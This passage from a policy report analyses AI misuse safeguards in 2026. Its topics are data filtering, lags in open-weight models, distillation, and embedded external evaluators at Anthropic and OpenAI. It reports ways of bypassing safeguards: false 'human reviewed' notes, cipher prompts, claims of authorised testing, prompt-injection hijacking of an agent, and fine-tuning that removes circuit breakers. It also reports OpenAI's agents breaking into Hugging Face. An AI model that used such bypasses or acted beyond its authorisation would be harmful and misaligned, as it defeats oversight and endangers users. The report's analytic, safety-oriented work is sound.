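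The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8 to 9 per cent of the training text. A less strict version used a classifier during the last phase of training to keep flagged documents about harmless biology, and deleted about 5 per cent of the documents in that phase. The classifier increased the computation required by less than 1 per cent.

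The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the models could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge showed no damage.

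The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted learning it throughout. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, have consistently failed within several hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It failed quickly even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer who adapted such a model for an honest purpose could remove the safeguard by accident.

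This is good evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, at least for a while. But the attack used only about one 1,800th as much text as the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use much more. The questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work, and the models were tiny by current standards.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right papers may not gain much from the model anyway. They also suggest that the developer of a hosted model could filter its training data and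 give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing knowledge.

Filtering training data probably suits biology better than cybersecurity. A developer can remove virology papers without making the model worse at most other things, but the skills needed to write an exploit overlap heavily with ordinary programming, which is much of what customers pay for.

### How long restriction delays access

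Restricting a hosted model achieves much less once an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate and a later one for cybersecurity alone.

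| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Simulated attacks on networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The leading open-weight model in AISI's tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. On the main simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A run cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

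It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so open models have caught up somewhat on its tests. Epoch AI's general estimates of the gap have grown slightly.

All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The private results may overstate the gap, however, because the testers often ran open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models.

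An average lag is also of little use for predicting how soon open models will catch up after a sudden jump. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when they will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest gains in cyber capability AISI had ever seen.

Even so, the measured lags are shorter than theorists have assumed. At Commey's baseline rate, 39 per cent of sophisticated adversaries would still lack a substitute after twelve months. If the average wait were five and a half months, the middle of AISI's range, only about 11 per cent would. This calculation assumes that the wait ends when a comparable model becomes available, but an adversary also needs hardware to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

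AISI thinks of the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. A few months' warning helps only if software companies use it to close gaps like this one between publishing a fix and shipping it.

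### Where blocked users go

There is little evidence that misusers move to open-weight models when a hosted model blocks them. The operator of the chikungunya platform sent refused requests to more permissive models, but many attackers seem to prefer regaining access to the hosted model.

The security company CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article, the groups mostly used versions of Claude, but also open-weight DeepSeek models. They got past the safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. One group compromised at least 15 organisations. CrowdStrike could study these groups because all four had left their systems open on the web, so more careful attackers may behave differently. Still, the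 case suggests that safeguards don't always drive criminals to open models, because people who can talk their way past a safeguard have no reason to switch.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a market in which criminals sell stolen logins for hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account, so buyers lose little if they are caught. The service Poison Claude charged 5 to 15 per cent of the official price, and an exposed status page showed 872 active users. Many of them may only have wanted cheaper access, but a blocked user with a little money can buy another account for the same model.

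LB.ua reports that criminals and state-linked hackers break into companies' cloud servers and run their own models there at the victim's expense. Google's threat analysts linked one such case to a Chinese espionage group. This shows that attackers use models outside any developer's control, but not that they turned to those models because a hosted one refused their requests.

Hugging Face is the clearest recent example of a blocked user turning to an open model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attempted exploit, CBS News reports. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

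### Theft and copying

Attackers can also get around cloud-only delivery by stealing the model's weights, either by breaking into a server or with an employee's help. This gives them the complete model at once. They can then retrain it like any open-weight model, and the developer can't recall it. Offering a model through several cloud partners increases this risk because each additional cloud that holds the weights has another copy to protect.

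Distillation copies a model's abilities using only its answers, without a break-in. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

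The companies bought access from resellers, who spread requests across many accounts on Anthropic's own service and on other companies' clouds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. A single request for data analysis looks harmless, so Anthropic had to look for thousands of similar ones arriving together. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

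The numbers rose sharply after that. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's September report attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, from over 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February cases. Anthropic had announced better detection and stricter identity checks in February, but these apparently did not stop heavy use by a small number of accounts. Anthropic also counted over 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days in July, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic says distillation was also the only kind of misuse in the report that reached its most capable models.

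Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. Exame reports that the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in September, which gives Anthropic's account some support.

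The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copies improved. Anthropic says its competitors' progress depends "in significant part" on extraction, but gives no measurement. It also warns that the copies are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. That is plausible, but if Claude's classifiers block detailed help with pathogens, the copying company doesn't get that help as training data. General programming skill does get copied, and it is useful for cyberattacks. Kimi K3 still did much worse than leading US models at developing exploits, and The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason.

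If Anthropic is right about the benefits, copying also shortens the lag. A hosted model would then help train the open-weight models that later make its restrictions less useful.

### Would autonomous weapons need the edge?

OpenAI doesn't explain in its February announcement why fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, would require edge deployment. The usual argument is that an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, and that a large model in a distant data centre takes time to answer. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres during a two-second wait, which is too far if it is chasing a moving vehicle.

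This argument is convincing for steering, but much less so for choosing targets, which can happen minutes or hours before an attack. A hosted model could search surveillance images, choose which vehicles to strike and send their positions to drones that fly there using simple onboard software. If nobody reviewed its choices, the system as a whole would select and attack targets without human approval, even though the model ran only in a data centre. Maintaining a connection isn't always hard either. American crews have flown armed drones over satellite links for more than twenty years, and a gun at a fixed base can use a cable.

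OpenAI makes a weaker, more defensible claim elsewhere in the same announcement, saying only that on edge devices "there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons". Keeping a model off the drone does rule out some weapons, particularly those that must recognise and pursue a target after losing their connection.

OpenAI's red line covers directing autonomous weapons by any route, so other layers would have to stop a hosted system that did this. A classifier might detect a request to rank forty vehicles for attack, but it couldn't determine whether an officer would check the ranking. No public evidence shows that anyone has built such a system with OpenAI's models. But hosted models already support military operations. TechSpot reports that the military used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

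OpenAI's refusal to deploy at the edge limits only what the Department can do with OpenAI's models. The Department could still put another company's model on a drone. Its May agreements include Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which it can inspect and modify, and future models from Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet released one. An open model can run on any suitable hardware without an outside classifier, and its supplier can't withdraw it. Several companies in the group have said that their technology won't be used for autonomous weapons, but the supplier of an open model has no technical way to check how it is used.

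### The case for openness

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that open models are safer for national security because their users can examine them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), based on a programme involving more than 45 specialists, argues more broadly that openness lets independent researchers look for faults, developers build their own safeguards, and people from different cultures help decide what counts as harmful. It also acknowledges serious gaps, including weak defences for AI agents and few safety tests in languages other than English.

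An advantage of open-weight models is that outsiders can switch off one safety layer to measure what it contributes, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with seven safeguards. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial safety stack. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could compare them. Such tests can show which methods are worth using, but not how well a particular company's hidden classifiers work.

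Downloadable models also distribute control more widely. A hosted model can change or disappear without its users' consent, as Fable's customers discovered, while a downloaded one keeps working. Gomes cites research which found that only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have specialised AI chips. In most countries, cloud-only delivery lets a foreign company and the government that regulates it decide who may use the best models and for what.

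Gomes also argues that restriction can make people less safe by pushing them towards tools that nobody monitors. His evidence comes mostly from related problems. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and 69 per cent of organisations in a survey of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increase harm overall. Gomes accepts that open weights allow people to remove safeguards, and proposes building controls into the chips that run the models. He acknowledges that chips already in use would lack those controls.

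Hugging Face's experience is stronger evidence, because safeguards obstructed a defender during a real attack. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and urged governments not to ban open weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Amodei also doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

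These arguments are stronger for having good open models than for immediately publishing the most dangerous capabilities. A developer can loosen restrictions that prove too strict, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1, but it can't take back published weights. Trusted access could give defenders what they need in the meantime, provided they get it before an attack rather than having to apply during an investigation, which is when Hugging Face needed help.

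## Safety staff and outside evaluators placed inside deployments

Running a model on controlled servers lets its developer add safeguards such as classifiers, but it takes a person working beside an analyst to ask why he wants to know the movements of forty people. AI companies use "embedded" for several kinds of people placed inside an organisation, most of whom are not there to monitor customers.

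A forward-deployed engineer works for the developer and helps a customer get the model running. An embedded safety researcher also works for the developer, but checks how well the safeguards work in use. An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and works inside the developer, with ongoing access to its models and safety work.

| | Forward-deployed engineer | Embedded safety researcher | Embedded evaluator |
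|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The developer | The developer | An outside organisation |
| Works inside | The customer | The customer | The developer |
| Can see | The customer's systems, as far as the work requires | Not public for OpenAI's military deployment | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Can stop a use | No known power | No known power | No |
| Can report to | The developer, within the customer's secrecy rules | The developer, within the customer's secrecy rules | The public, usually after redactions |

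Outside evaluators can tell the public more than the developer's staff can, but they see less of what customers do. Anthropic's evaluators have no access to customer data, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report. They can study how a classifier performs in tests, but presumably can't read the conversations in which a customer is misusing Claude. A safety researcher inside the customer's deployment might be able to read those conversations but be forbidden to discuss them.

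### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI promised the Department of War security-cleared engineers to help the government and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment researchers try to make models act as their developers intend.) The phrase "in the loop" usually describes a person who must approve a machine's action before it takes effect. OpenAI doesn't claim that its researchers will do this, and the volume of requests would probably make it impractical. The company says they will "help improve systems over time" and describes its staff as "additional assurance", which sounds more like periodic review. It doesn't say in its announcement how many researchers will be involved or whether they can block a request.

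The Intercept reports that, under the contract amendment of 27 February, the engineers help government employees install and use the system and can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run US military operations. Its account of the released text mentions no safety researchers, although the blacked-out section on oversight may cover them.

All four companies that signed contracts in July 2025 also agreed to send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated event. They would also hold "risk forecasting" sessions to predict the dangers of future models, so that the Department isn't taken by surprise. In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats. An exercise could be a good way to test a limit on use. For example, if officers and engineers acted out a request to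 track forty people, they might discover before a real request came in that they disagreed about what the contract forbids. But the stated purpose of the contracts is to improve military advantage and decision-making, and the published description doesn't require the exercises to test limits.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the engineers work "in lockstep" with the Department on surveillance and targeting. An engineer whose job is to make a system useful will naturally treat a refusal as a fault to fix. Heidy Khlaaf similarly objects to the forecasting sessions. She thinks they create a conflict of interest by letting companies assess the risks of their own products, and she would prefer independent assessment.

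Having staff on site helps because much of the evidence about misuse isn't in the text of a request. Someone who knows the operation can find out whether the forty people are foreign officers, and may notice when staff start breaking a forbidden task into permissible pieces. This is a good reason to have somebody there, but it applies equally to an engineer and a safety researcher. The researcher's advantage is a separate assignment, which helps little if both report to the manager responsible for keeping the customer happy.

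Hundreds of Google employees sent their chief executive a letter asking him to refuse classified work. They argued that harmful use could happen without their knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. Cleared colleagues on site would know more about such use, though the rest of the staff might not. The same article quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, calling guardrails "negotiable". A researcher who wants to tighten a safeguard may therefore have to reopen a commercial negotiation.

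### Government testers with deep access

OpenAI has published no findings from its cleared researchers. The closest direct evidence comes from 2025, when CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards with far more access than a customer gets. Both companies described the testing that September. The testers worked for governments and examined the safeguards, not a customer's behaviour, but their work shows what people can find with inside access.

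CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. This worked about half the time and let the attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. The flaws endangered the product's users, which is a different problem from users asking for forbidden help. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

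AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased versions of the safeguards and let them read the chain of thought of its monitoring models. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further classifier training.

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, along with the scores the classifiers assigned. The testers got past early versions with notes falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content, and with requests written in cipher. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

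Scores like these show a tester which changes bring a prompt closer to getting through, so access plausibly helped. But neither company compared the results with those of a team without access, and their accounts list repairs but not miss rates before and after them. The institutes also tested products before or around release. OpenAI reports in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers, including the two institutes, received early versions and final candidates of its o3 model. None of this work required anyone to stay inside a company for months.

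### The September pledges

The argument for placing outside evaluators inside companies for longer grew stronger after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) had described outside assessment as tests on frontier models that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would like the work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

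The investigation of the break-in showed how little a short visit allows. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another research group had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

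On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Negotiating the terms was harder. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for assessors that included time to fix problems before findings were published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

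By the end of November the arrangements looked like this.

| Evaluator | Inside | Subject | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to an internal risk assessor's | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
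| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Limited, at an early stage | Limited, at an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine controls | Six staff for four months; selected models and employees | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; monitoring | Records and model versions from that run | After redactions |
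| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", otherwise undefined | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Hardly any of this work concerns misuse by customers. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo might establish that a model never works against its developers without learning whether a customer uses it to track protesters. SecureBio's review comes closest to addressing misuse, since chemical and biological weapons are a central misuse risk, but SecureBio has the weakest publication rights of any evaluator whose terms are known. Anthropic says it will consider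 expanding those rights after the review.

### How much access "employee-like" means

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a fairly good example of placing outside evaluators inside a deployment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access and would publish its assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged documents are off limits. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

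Accenture's independence as an evaluator is more open to question. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

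OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Those staff were to start in early December, with access to raw chains of thought and at least one unreleased model. They can request more access and will publicly report which requests OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full, unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

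Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo's team will examine training, tests and internal use at OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can interview only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can propose others. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

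Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. She values conversations with employees because outsiders can learn from them what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop. He was one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, so he may have a grievance, but he knows better than most what the investigators needed.

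OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also tied the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that six AI companies signed in September. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met the Accord's commitment, and he welcomes the choice of evaluators. But he concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's commitment, which seems right based on the published terms.

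### What an evaluator can tell the public

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. It followed an 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR had unusually deep access, including staff interviews and data on unreleased models. The work began before the September pledge and was separate from it.

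METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details would show competitors how to move faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

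The right to publish conclusions is still valuable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee would have found it much harder to state that second conclusion publicly.

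Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators' verdicts aren't enough. Cotra says the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that people lose control of AI systems) is too young for outsiders to rely on private judgement, so researchers need to see the evidence itself. Evidence about misuse should be easier to share. An evaluator has to keep a working jailbreak secret, but could report how many test attacks a safeguard missed without teaching anyone to repeat them.

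### The analogy with resident inspectors

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputed the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that banks get rotating teams of examiners who follow decades of established procedure, whereas six people at a frontier developer will struggle just to keep up with the documents.

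Inspections in other industries are only an analogy for AI, but researchers have measured their effects. In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021) used the partly random selection of Italian banks for on-site inspection to study what inspections change. After an inspection, banks classified more of their existing loans as non-performing, which suggests that they had been understating their losses. They also lent less to weak firms and more to healthy ones. The inspectors came only for a limited visit, so the study shows the value of checking records on site but not of embedding inspectors with staff.

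Examiners who work closely with an organization can lose their objectivity, though the evidence on resident examiners is mostly testimony. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had not seen the financial crisis coming. Staff told him that examiners deferred too readily to the banks they oversaw. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), a study of nearly 17,000 factory audits, found that auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and also when the factory paid for the audit. The US nuclear regulator normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, partly to preserve objectivity.

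A bank examiner is also backed by a regulator that can order changes. METR can publish a criticism, but Anthropic can ignore it. OpenAI's cleared researchers resemble resident inspectors even less, because they work for the company whose contract depends on the deployment.

### A trial that could measure the effect

Nobody has published a study that measures whether embedded researchers reduce misuse. This would be hard to measure from the Department of War deployment alone, because that deployment has no comparison group.

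A developer with many large customers could run a randomized trial with, say, 60 similar deployments split into three groups of 20. The first group would keep the ordinary safety stack. The second would add a safety researcher who read the logs from the developer's office, and the third would add one who worked on site with the same logs and hours. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much working on site helps, beyond the benefit of extra attention.

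The main test would count how many simulated harmful projects the researchers discovered. A separate team would run ten in each deployment, unannounced, through the accounts of cooperating staff. Results within one deployment tend to resemble each other, so the 200 projects in a group carry less information than 200 independent ones. The usual correction divides the number of projects by

$$1+(k-1)r$$

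where $k$ is the number of projects per deployment and $r$ is the correlation between their results. With ten projects and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and 200 projects count as about 105. If off-site researchers found half the projects and on-site researchers found 70 per cent, the trial would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.

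Better detection doesn't prove that misuse fell. To measure misuse, reviewers would have to read a random sample of real requests, with the customers' consent and without knowing which group each deployment belonged to. Even 20,000 requests from each group might be too few. If one request in 1,000 broke the agreed limits and on-site researchers halved that rate, samples of that size would contain about 20 breaches in one group and 10 in the other, a gap that could still be due to chance. The team should also record whether staff moved work to other models once they knew that a researcher was present. Replacing half the on-site researchers after six months would help show whether familiarity makes them less vigilant, as it seems to do with factory auditors.

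A military version could randomly assign commands instead of customers, since the contract already allows OpenAI's engineers to work in several commands. Cleared testers would plant the projects, and the public would need to know only how many were planted in each group and how many of those the researchers caught. Neither number would reveal an operation, but the Department would have to agree to let OpenAI's staff test its officers.
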